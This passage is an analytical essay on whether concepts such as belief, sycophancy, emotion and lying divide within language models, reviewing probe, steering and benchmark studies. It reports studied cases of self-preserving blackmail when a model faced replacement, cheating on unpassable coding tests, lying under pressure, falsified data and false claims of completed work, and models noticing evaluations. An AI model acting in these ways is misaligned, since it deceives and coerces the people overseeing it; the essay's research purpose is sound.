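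Removing the ten strongest verbalizable concepts at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on questions that required two steps of reasoning to near zero. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice tests or on finding answers in a text. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from its own text. Writing out the counts may have helped in the coin experiments for the same reason.

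The study also provides some evidence that the model can report something about its current state. When researchers added a concept such as lightning to the activations for the user's message and asked whether the model detected an implanted thought, it usually named the concept. Predicting how its state would respond to new evidence is harder.

The unreported line length resembles the subdoxastic states that Stich described in people, because it guides behaviour without being available for general reasoning. But a single question made it available, whereas asking English speakers for the rule for ordering adjectives does not enable them to state it. If every subcategory of belief must influence what a model says, infers and does, the line length does not qualify as a belief while the model uses it only to break lines. It may qualify once a question brings it into the verbalizable part, so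 whether a model believes that a line has 46 characters could depend on whether anyone has asked.

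## Whether sycophancy and emotion divide, and what separate directions prove

"Sycophancy" refers to a behavior, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, whereas "belief" refers to an internal state that researchers infer from behavior. People then infer a motive from sycophancy, such as a wish to please, but the behavior could have several causes, just as a cough may come from a cold or from smoke. The word would still be clear if the causes differed, but it would be a mistake to assume that every case has the same one.

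Sycophancy is still a useful comparison for belief, because researchers have tried to divide it with the same probes and steering vectors. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a user's plain statement of opinion reliably made models agree, while a claim to expertise made almost no difference. This suggests that models don't give way out of deference to people who seem to know more, though that would be an easy guess to make.

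### How the word widened

Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters powerful people insincerely to gain something. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* to trace how the word's meaning changed in AI research. Early writers on AI safety often kept the motive and wrote about strategic or deceptive models. Most later researchers dropped the motive because they can't observe a model's intentions. At first they used the word for agreeing with a user on questions that have a right answer.

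Researchers then applied the word "sycophancy" to questions without a correct answer. One group counted a model as sycophantic if it moved further towards the user's opinion than an ideal reasoner would, given the same evidence. Another counted a model as sycophantic if it protected the user's self-image too much, for example by giving vague advice or accepting the user's one-sided account of a quarrel.

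Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, but only one covered replies that quietly flatter a user's abilities, for example by criticising less strictly. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, and 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that siding with a user's position counts as sycophancy, whether the model does so openly or by selecting evidence that supports it. They also counted open flattery, but did not consistently count a warm tone or softened feedback.

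SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests models on personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic, though the two benchmarks may have tested different versions of it. A school that assumed both benchmarks measure the same thing, because both call it "sycophancy", might choose a mathematics tutor by its ELEPHANT score and get the model most likely to give in when a pupil insists on a wrong answer. The school could avoid this jingle fallacy by reading what each benchmark measures, without knowing anything about the inside of the model.

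### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked inside models for divisions between sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine. Sycophantic praise is telling the user how brilliant they are, whether or not their answer is right. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had expressed a view, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with errors. They introduced the user as a professor of mathematics to make sure that the praise was excessive.

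They found a direction for each behaviour by averaging activations from the end of the model's reply and subtracting one average from another. This difference-in-means method also produces many steering vectors. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

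Steering was selective too. On average across layers, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to Qwen3-30B changed that behaviour 23 times as much as it changed the most affected of the other behaviours. The ratio was 22 for praise and 17 for genuine agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratios were 7, 37 and 8, in the same order.

The ratios for agreement are weaker evidence of separate directions than they appear. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could barely fall. If a single tendency to agree produced both, strengthening it would therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and weakening it would lower only genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement, so a single tendency could have produced much the same result.

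A second experiment left more room for change. It used 2,451 prompts in which users suggested answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its replies and with true claims in about 6 per cent. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 percentage points and with true claims by 0.2. Adding it raised the two rates by 2.9 and 0.1 points. The researchers report that the average change was about 26 times as large for misinformation as for true claims.

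But genuine agreement started so low that it could hardly have fallen by 4.5 points. Subtracting the direction reduced sycophantic agreement by about 9 per cent of its starting rate and genuine agreement by 3 per cent, only a threefold difference. Steering along the direction for genuine agreement gives better evidence of separation, because it changed genuine agreement by 15 to 20 per cent of its starting rate and sycophantic agreement by no more than about 1 per cent.

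The case for separating praise from agreement is stronger. The direction for praise had no measurable effect on agreement with misinformation, although agreement had plenty of room to change. So a developer who removes flattery from an assistant should not expect it to endorse fewer errors.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement might divide further, into agreement with factual errors and agreement with opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with short conversations. In one factual conversation, the user says that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, the assistant corrects this, and the user says the correction is wrong. In the opinion conversations, the user expresses a strong view, the assistant disagrees or takes a neutral position, and the user rejects its reply. The model then writes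 the next message, which counts as sycophantic if it accepts the user's position.

The researchers trained probes and made steering vectors on one kind of conversation, then tested them on the other. For the probe scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering results show the largest change in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
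| Factual probe, on facts and then on opinions | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, on opinions and then on facts | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with the factual and then the opinion vector | 68, 64 | 22, 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with the opinion and then the factual vector | 80, 82 | 59, 19 |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The two kinds of sycophancy look like one in Gemma and two in Llama, though they are not completely separate in Llama, since each vector still had some effect on the other behaviour.

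The agreement in Gemma could partly reflect its writing style. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the probes. In the published examples, Gemma's sycophantic replies begin by telling users they are right to challenge a fact or right to push back on an opinion. A probe that detected this kind of opening would work on both. A vector that only made Gemma more likely to begin this way would also raise both kinds of sycophancy, because the rest of the reply would probably agree with the user too.

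The contrast between the models also depends partly on which layer the researchers used to measure the cosine. They used one layer in each model, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the cosine between two directions could fall from 0.99 to 0.07 between layers of the same model. The probe results make it less likely that the choice of layer explains the whole contrast.

The division had some practical use, whatever its cause. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with one combined vector, they could cut factual sycophancy only to 11 per cent and opinion sycophancy only to 14 per cent without spoiling its replies. With separate, independently adjustable vectors, they got down to 9 and 7 per cent. Some improvement was likely even if both vectors acted on the same cause, because two adjustable strengths give researchers more settings to choose from than one.

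### Emotion concepts in Claude

"Emotion" can mean a feeling, emotional behaviour, or the concept a writer uses to describe a frightened character. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts of this last kind in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories about a character who felt each emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main patterns that also occurred in neutral text.

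The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation and not only its wording. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the vector seems to have reflected how dangerous the situation was.

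Steering with the vectors changed several behaviours. When the model chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised its rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points.

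In a fictional scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company was about to replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative.

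The researchers also gave the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent to 70 per cent as they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it. In one case the model cheated though its text showed no sign of desperation. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, while subtracting them reduced it but made the replies harsher.

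Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They say these do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Whose emotion it is

The vectors came from stories about fictional characters, so it is unclear whether they describe a character or the model. The researchers created dialogues in which a user and an assistant had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the emotion of the other party. Both sets worked the same way for the user, the assistant and characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2", and the researchers found no representation reserved for the assistant.

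They also looked for an emotion that lasted while a character hid it or talked about something else. In four of the five kinds of scenario, a classifier trained on such dialogues picked the right emotion out of 15 in 71 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues.

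A lasting state may be unnecessary, since a model can look back at the earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant. Li and colleagues proposed something similar for beliefs about coins, which their models seemed to work out again from the record each time. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could have missed a lasting state.

The study therefore does not separate an emotion that the model attributes to a character from an emotional state of the model's own. That distinction is easier for belief, since a model can represent Anna's false belief about the cup without sharing it. For emotion, the same representation that the model uses for a desperate character in a story also changes its behavior when it writes as the assistant.

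The assistant may be just one more character, whose desperation the model represents as a novelist might. But the model acts as the assistant, so this representation can make the model blackmail someone. An evaluator who wants to predict blackmail doesn't need to decide whether the desperation belongs to the model or the character. That distinction matters for whether the model itself could suffer, and calling the desperation a "functional emotion" doesn't answer that question.

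*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that a human emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's emotion vectors only modulate its output. It also points out that the neural signatures of human emotions vary, while the study found a consistent representation for each emotion.

But the method would have produced one vector per word however many emotional states the model had, so we cannot use the number of vectors to count those states. If "guilty" covered two different states, averaging over all the guilty stories would have blended them into a single vector. The separate vectors for "afraid" and "scared" also do not show that the model has two kinds of fear.

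### What a small cosine leaves open

Two behaviours can have nearly perpendicular directions and still share a cause, although researchers often take a small overlap between directions as a sign of separate mechanisms. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares a direction for resisting a user's doubts with directions for truth, finds limited overlap, and suggests that the two abilities have "related but distinct mechanisms". That may be right, but the limited overlap doesn't prove it.

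Suppose a model gives way to users on both facts and opinions partly because of a shared component, u, which represents an inclination to give way. Each behaviour also has its own cue component. The one for facts, c₁, might represent taking back a correction, and the one for opinions, c₂, might represent adopting the user's view. All three have length one and are at right angles to one another.

If the cues are as strong as the shared component, the difference-in-means method would find the directions u + c₁ and u + c₂. The cosine between them is the sum of the products of their matching components, divided by the product of their lengths. Only u appears in both directions, so the sum is 1. Each direction has a length of √2, so the cosine is 0.5.

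Now suppose that the cues are three times as strong. The directions are u + 3c₁ and u + 3c₂. The sum is still 1, but each length is now √(1 + 9), or √10, so the cosine is 1/10, or 0.1. The shared component is exactly as large as before. In general, if the cues have strength k:

cosine = 1 / (1 + k²)

Even a negative cosine such as Llama's −0.11 does not rule out a shared component. If the cues have strength 3, a cosine of about −0.23 between them would produce that value even with a shared component.

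The two kinds of agreement in Qwen3-30B may be a real example. They differ in whether the claim is true, and many models seem to have directions for truth. Suppose that both kinds share a component a for agreeing with the user, but have opposite truth components, kt and −kt. The direction for genuine agreement is then a + kt, the direction for sycophantic agreement is a − kt, and the cosine between them is (1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

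Vennemeyer and colleagues found cosines of 0.99 in early layers, 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25. The formula gives these values when k is 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. So the model could carry the same agreement component through all these layers and gradually add information about whether the claim is true, rather than switch from one mechanism to two. The match shows only that the cosines don't rule this out, because k can be adjusted to fit each one.

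A large cosine can mislead in the opposite way, by making separate causes look like one. Suppose a model gives way on facts for one reason and on opinions for another, but apologises in both cases. The activations after each reply would then share a large component for apologising, which would make the two directions similar.

### The intervention that would tell

Selective steering does not rule out a shared cause, though it seems to be stronger evidence than geometry because it tests what a direction does. Two hypotheses illustrate this for cues of strength 3. If the cause is shared, the model gives way on a fact when the amounts of u and c₁ together exceed 3.5, and on an opinion when those of u and c₂ do. If the causes are separate, it gives way on a fact when c₁ alone exceeds 2.5, and on an opinion when c₂ alone does. In that case, u has no effect and might only indicate that the user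 is insistent.

| Intervention | If u is a shared cause | If the causes are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Add u + 3c₁ to a neutral state | The model gives way only on facts | The model gives way only on facts |
| Remove c₁ in both kinds of conversation | It stops giving way only on facts | It stops giving way only on facts |
| Remove u in both kinds of conversation | It stops giving way on both | It gives way on both as before |

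The first two rows appear to show selective control of one behaviour, but the results are the same under both hypotheses. Reversing the roles of c₁ and c₂ would complete a double dissociation but still not show which hypothesis is right. To find out, researchers have to remove the shared component while leaving the cues in place, and see whether both behaviours stop.

In a related check, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed from each behaviour's direction any component along the directions for the other two before steering, and steering still worked. But in the example, removing u + 3c₂ from u + 3c₁ leaves 0.9u + 3c₁ − 0.3c₂, which still contains nine-tenths of the shared component, u. The researchers removed a larger set of directions, drawn from nine datasets, which would remove more of u but not necessarily all of it.

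Researchers could look for u, the shared component, by averaging directions from many kinds of sycophancy. Averaging would keep u the same size while shrinking the cues that differ between kinds. As a control, they could remove a random direction of the same size. They should also check that the model still answers neutral questions properly, since damage to its general ability could stop both behaviours too.

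Even this test gives clear evidence only if the behaviours stop. In *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), a Gemma 2 model responded to 948 situations that put social pressure on it. Instructions gave it a persona that agreed with people for one of three reasons: out of warmth, to win their approval or to avoid conflict. Adding eight directions to the model's neutral state reproduced 98 per cent of the change in behaviour for the approval-seeking persona and 86 per cent for the warm one, but only 40 per cent for the conflict-avoiding one. Yet removing such directions from the personas changed the output by less than 7 per cent.

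Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these tendencies in several redundant ways. They removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could also have recovered the information from the instructions. If removing u had as little effect, the reason might likewise be that the model had another source for the same information, rather than that the causes were separate.

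Researchers can also test the parts of a model that produce a direction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a small set of attention heads that signal that a statement is wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing these heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on facts hardly changed. When a user expressed an opinion, the same heads were active but wrote their output in a direction perpendicular to the one they used for facts, much as in the example. If silencing the heads also changed how often the model endorsed opinions, the heads would be a shared cause of both behaviours.

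### How finely to divide a mechanism

Researchers could count those attention heads as one mechanism, because the same parts do both jobs, or as two, because the parts produce different outputs. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that facts about mechanisms alone do not settle such disputes. A common rule in science is to split a category if different mechanisms underlie it, and to merge two categories if they share a mechanism. Craver argued that to apply this rule, scientists first have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one ends and another begins, and that these decisions depend partly on what they want to explain.

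Research on sycophancy illustrates his point. Jain and colleagues write in their abstract that the three personas rely on distinct attention circuitry, but in their detailed findings they report that the personas largely share a set of attention heads and that only the warm persona has dedicated ones. Both descriptions could fit the same network at different levels of detail.

In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël found that one part of a single weight matrix mediated sycophancy in ten of eleven models. That matrix is in an MLP layer, whereas Pandey found the crucial components in attention heads. The heads might detect that a claim is wrong, and the matrix might help determine whether the model goes along with it. This could count as one mechanism with two steps or as two mechanisms, depending on the purpose of counting.

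A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy in Llama by steering has reason to count factual and opinion sycophancy separately, because each responds better to its own vector. A developer who wants to know why training produces both might count them as one, if both arise because people reward models for agreeing with them. These counts are compatible, and Craver's argument does not make them arbitrary, because once someone asks whether silencing particular heads will reduce both behaviours, only an experiment can answer.

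Differences between models are a further problem for any general taxonomy based on mechanisms. If the contrast Baez and colleagues found is real, "sycophancy" would need two mechanistic subcategories in Llama-3.1-8B and only one in Gemma-3-12B. Researchers might have to redraw the categories for each new model. They could instead define subcategories by behaviour, as Ye and colleagues do, and report which ones share a mechanism in each model. "Agrees with a false claim" and "endorses an opinion" would then mean the same thing for every model, even if one vector controlled both in Gemma but not in Llama.

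Some divisions may be more general than others. The separation between praise and agreement appeared in all five models that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined, so there is a stronger case for including it in a general taxonomy than for including the separation between facts and opinions, which appeared in one of two models.

The same caution applies to belief, since the split between stated estimates and continuations in Llama-3.1-8B's coin predictions largely disappeared in a larger model.

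## Whether tests for lying must say which state they mean

On the usual definition, a liar says something they believe is false and wants someone else to accept it. A person who gives wrong directions by mistake has not lied, and neither has an actor who gives them on stage. Saying that a language model lied therefore implies that it believed its statement was false. Researchers who mistake some other internal state for that belief may call a model's mistake a lie, or miss a real lie.

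### How the MASK benchmark works

Many tests that developers presented as measuring honesty only checked whether a model's answers were true, so models that knew more looked more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

They wrote 1,500 examples and published 1,000 of them. Each concerns a proposition that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.) The test has three steps:

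1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. Separately, they ask it about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.
2. A second language model reads each reply and records which answer it gives, if any. A phrase such as "some people say" does not count as an answer.
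3. A program compares the answers. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief, and a reply under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. Evasive replies and inconsistent neutral answers go into a separate category.

When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4 per cent of cases.

Among the leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more. The link between computing power and lying depends partly on how the test measures belief. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B lied in 13.1 per cent of examples, half as often as Claude, but it answered honestly in only 13.9 per cent, compared with Claude's 47.6. In most of the remaining examples, it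 either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. When the researchers left out examples where a model had no belief, larger models still lied more, but the link was weaker.

Some later scores are much higher. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines its honesty score as the proportion of honest responses, and gives about 45 per cent for the model it assesses and 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent. But Ren and colleagues had found that this model answered honestly in only 24.7 per cent of examples and avoided lying in 55.1 per cent. The starting score of 53.6 therefore probably includes evasions, and some of the improvement may be further evasion. Comparing the 81.2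 with the 88.3 because both papers call them honesty scores would risk the jingle fallacy.

### Which belief the test measures

MASK defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues chose this definition deliberately and don't claim to settle whether models believe things as people do. The definition is closest to the simplest reading of "the model believes X", which is that the model answers X when asked.

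The test measures the model's belief in a neutral conversation, not while the model writes the reply under pressure. Ren and colleagues assume that the belief carries over. To make this more likely, they left out prompts that claim to present new evidence. The assumption can still fail, as it often did in Yang's experiments on models that take back their answers.

One of MASK's six types of example has no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the relevant facts. The "belief" in these examples is a claim that the model has just read. An overall MASK score therefore covers both claims that a model retains in its weights and claims that it holds only within a conversation.

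The test also does not check whether the model intends to mislead anyone. The researchers chose situations in which a false reply could plausibly deceive somebody. As a check, they asked GPT-4o a follow-up question, designed to take it out of its persona, to see whether it would admit to lying. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise its false statements, but weaker evidence that it had meant to deceive, since an actor would also admit after the play that his lines were untrue.

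A high honesty score on MASK may not predict how well a model deceives elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on twelve models and compared their scores with their success as the imposter in a game of deception. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average imposter. The researchers present this comparison as exploratory and do not claim that MASK predicts success in the game. Bluffing in a game is also not lying in the same way that falsifying a grant application is.

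### Changed belief, role-play and intent to mislead

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough such examples, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

In one MASK example, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as a lie. But the reply read like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation. If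 it was knowingly writing fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

They tested this by telling the model, after MASK prompts, that it could stop role-playing and asking it to describe itself. It almost always went back to being Gemini. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, but it may not have considered this until they asked.

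A different prompt had a more lasting effect. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, and it kept claiming to be Qwen even after they said it could stop role-playing. It gave up the claim only after extensive questioning and convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. They conclude that the instructions had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, its false statement was sincere, but a test that compared the statement with Gemini's usual answer would class it as a lie.

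Gemini might just have been obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because the effect disappeared when they told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. But an obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently, because permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend more clearly than it cancels a plain statement of identity. Smith and colleagues also observed informally that Gemini did not take on implausible identities, such as those of political figures, in the same way. This is better evidence because a belief should depend on how plausible the claim is, as it did for the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by training.

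When a model gives one answer in one conversation and the opposite in another, the transcripts can look the same whether its belief changed, it was performing, or it told a deliberate lie. Researchers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable knowledge of what a language model wants, and that a model in an ordinary conversation can act only by producing more words. They think agents that use tools may provide clearer cases, since an agent's actions could contradict its claims.

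MASK can also miss lies. In another example, a model playing a church's assistant admitted that the staff knew about a rodent problem, but invented reassuring details, such as a claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK classed the reply as honest because the proposition it checked concerned only what the staff knew. Smith and colleagues accept that such mistakes matter less for the benchmark's main purpose, comparing how often different models lie. They matter more when researchers use the labels to decide whether a particular reply was a lie, as some have done.

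Researchers can disagree about whether a model has made a statement at all. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a new automated judge that counted a model as lying when it continued a user's draft that claimed George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. The benchmark's judge had decided that the model was not committed to the claim. Of the new judge's 13 false alarms on such drafts, 11 were of this kind.

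### One false statement and three verdicts

Suppose a prompt asks a model to play Rosa, a travel agent in Sydney whose firm earns more from local tours than from flights. A client wants to see the national parliament and asks whether Sydney is the capital. The model writes, "Rosa smiles. 'Yes, Sydney is the capital. I've booked your tour.'" The model has a working booking tool but does not use it. Three evaluators try to work out what the model believed.

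One of them follows MASK. In new conversations that don't mention Rosa, she asks the model for the capital of Australia five times, and it answers "Canberra" every time. Since its reply as Rosa contradicts this answer and would benefit the firm, she reports that the model lied.

Another evaluator applies a truth probe while the model writes its reply as Rosa. The probe scores "Sydney is the capital" 0.9 for truth. He concludes that the prompt changed the model's belief, much as the other prompt seemed to change Gemini's belief about its identity. He therefore reports an error rather than a lie.

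Their colleague looks for the claim that guides the model's actions. She notices that the model described a booking without making one, whereas an agent trying to make the sale would have used the tool. When she ends the scene and asks for a real flight to the capital, the model books one to Canberra. She concludes that it accepted the claim about Sydney only for the story, and reports role-play.

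| Meaning of "belief" | Evidence | Verdict | Possible response by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer | "Canberra" five times out of five | Lie | Train the model to resist commercial pressure |
| Truth-probe reading | 0.9 for "Sydney is the capital" | Error | Find out why the prompt changed the reading |
| Claim that guides action | No tour booked, then a flight to Canberra | Role-play | Train the model to leave the role when someone may rely on it |

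All three sets of measurements could be accurate. If the evaluators reported only their verdicts, the developer would not know which response to choose and might think two of them had made mistakes. If they also said what they had measured, the developer could see that the results are compatible. For example, the probe may have detected what is true for Rosa, not what the model takes to be true of Australia, in which case its reading would fit the verdict of role-play.

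The evaluators could test their explanations by changing the scenario, as Smith and colleagues recommend for such cases. If the model had made an error, it should correct itself when the client shows it an atlas. If it was lying to make a sale, it should stop when telling the truth would be more profitable. If it was role-playing, it should drop the role when the prompt makes clear that a real traveller is relying on the answer. No single test would be enough, because a liar might also back down when shown an atlas. Even if the model was role-playing, a real client who trusted the reply would still end up in the wrong city.

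### Scoring without belief

An evaluator could avoid the question of belief by recording only whether the reply was false. That may be enough for a traveller who needs accurate information, but this method cannot distinguish a lie from an error, so more knowledgeable models would again look more honest. It would also miss a lie that happened to be true. If a model wrongly believed Sydney was the capital and said "Canberra" to mislead the client, it would pass. Smith and colleagues consider building detectors for false statements instead of deception, but they would limit these to statements the model knows are false, so the detectors would still depend on what the model believes.

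Another option is to record that the model's answer changed under pressure. MASK already comes close to this, since its figures would be the same if "contradicted its neutral answer" replaced "lied". An eliminativist might prefer that wording, and it is enough to show that a sales prompt makes a model less reliable. But it puts Gemini's claim to be Qwen, the secret service scene and a calculated fraud in the same category. It also misses any lie the model tells in every conversation, including the neutral one. To find such a lie, evaluators would need some other sign of what the model believes, such as an action or an internal state.

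Tests that leave out belief work better for some other behaviours. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone outside the scenario will grade or monitor it. In a post, OpenAI notes that identifying metagaming does not require determining what the model believes about its situation. Evaluators can look for this reasoning in the model's chain of thought, but they will miss any that it does not write down.

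### Deception in developers' reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, measures deception of users mainly by counting misleading reports. One test looks for false claims at the end of a coding task, such as a claim that the model completed an action or checked its work. Another disables the search tool and counts how often the model fails to mention this. At the highest level of reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as Astra in the first test and failed to mention the disabled tool ten times as often in the second.

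The card describes no separate measure of belief for these tests, so a model that misread its results could count as deceptive, along with one that hid a failure. The problem is smaller here than in the Sydney example, because the record of a coding task shows what information the model had. If the model never ran any tests on its code, ignorance is unlikely to explain its claim that they passed, although it might have lost track during a long task.

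OpenAI has previously used a model's reasoning to separate errors from lies. Futurism's *Scheming AI* reports that OpenAI found invented content in just over half a per cent of answers from its 2024 model o1-preview. It judged about two-thirds of these cases intentional because the model's reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was wrong. This method may work less well for Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges that it can be hard to tell honest mistakes from strategic behaviour by actions alone.

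The Astra card also includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for "strategic deception". This covers cases in which a system strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. The word "strategically" rules out honest mistakes, while the mention of omissions makes the definition broader than MASK's. (The post announcing *The MASK Benchmark* explains that it treats lies of omission as evasion.)

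In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It never did so in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections, which is better evidence of deception than the false data alone. But in 41 and 51 per cent of samples, at the two levels of effort that Apollo reports, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thinks the low rates of misbehaviour are little evidence about the model's alignment. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

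According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes truthfulness, calibration and non-deception. A truthful model asserts only what it believes, a calibrated one expresses appropriate uncertainty, and a non-deceptive one avoids creating false impressions, for instance through misleading framing. These definitions separate lies from errors and count misleading true statements as deceptive. But "believes" could refer to the model's neutral answer, a probe reading or the claim that guides its actions, so evaluators who applied the definition of truthfulness to Rosa's reply could reach different verdicts. They could avoid this by reporting, for example, that the model contradicted its neutral answer while playing a travel agent and made no real booking.
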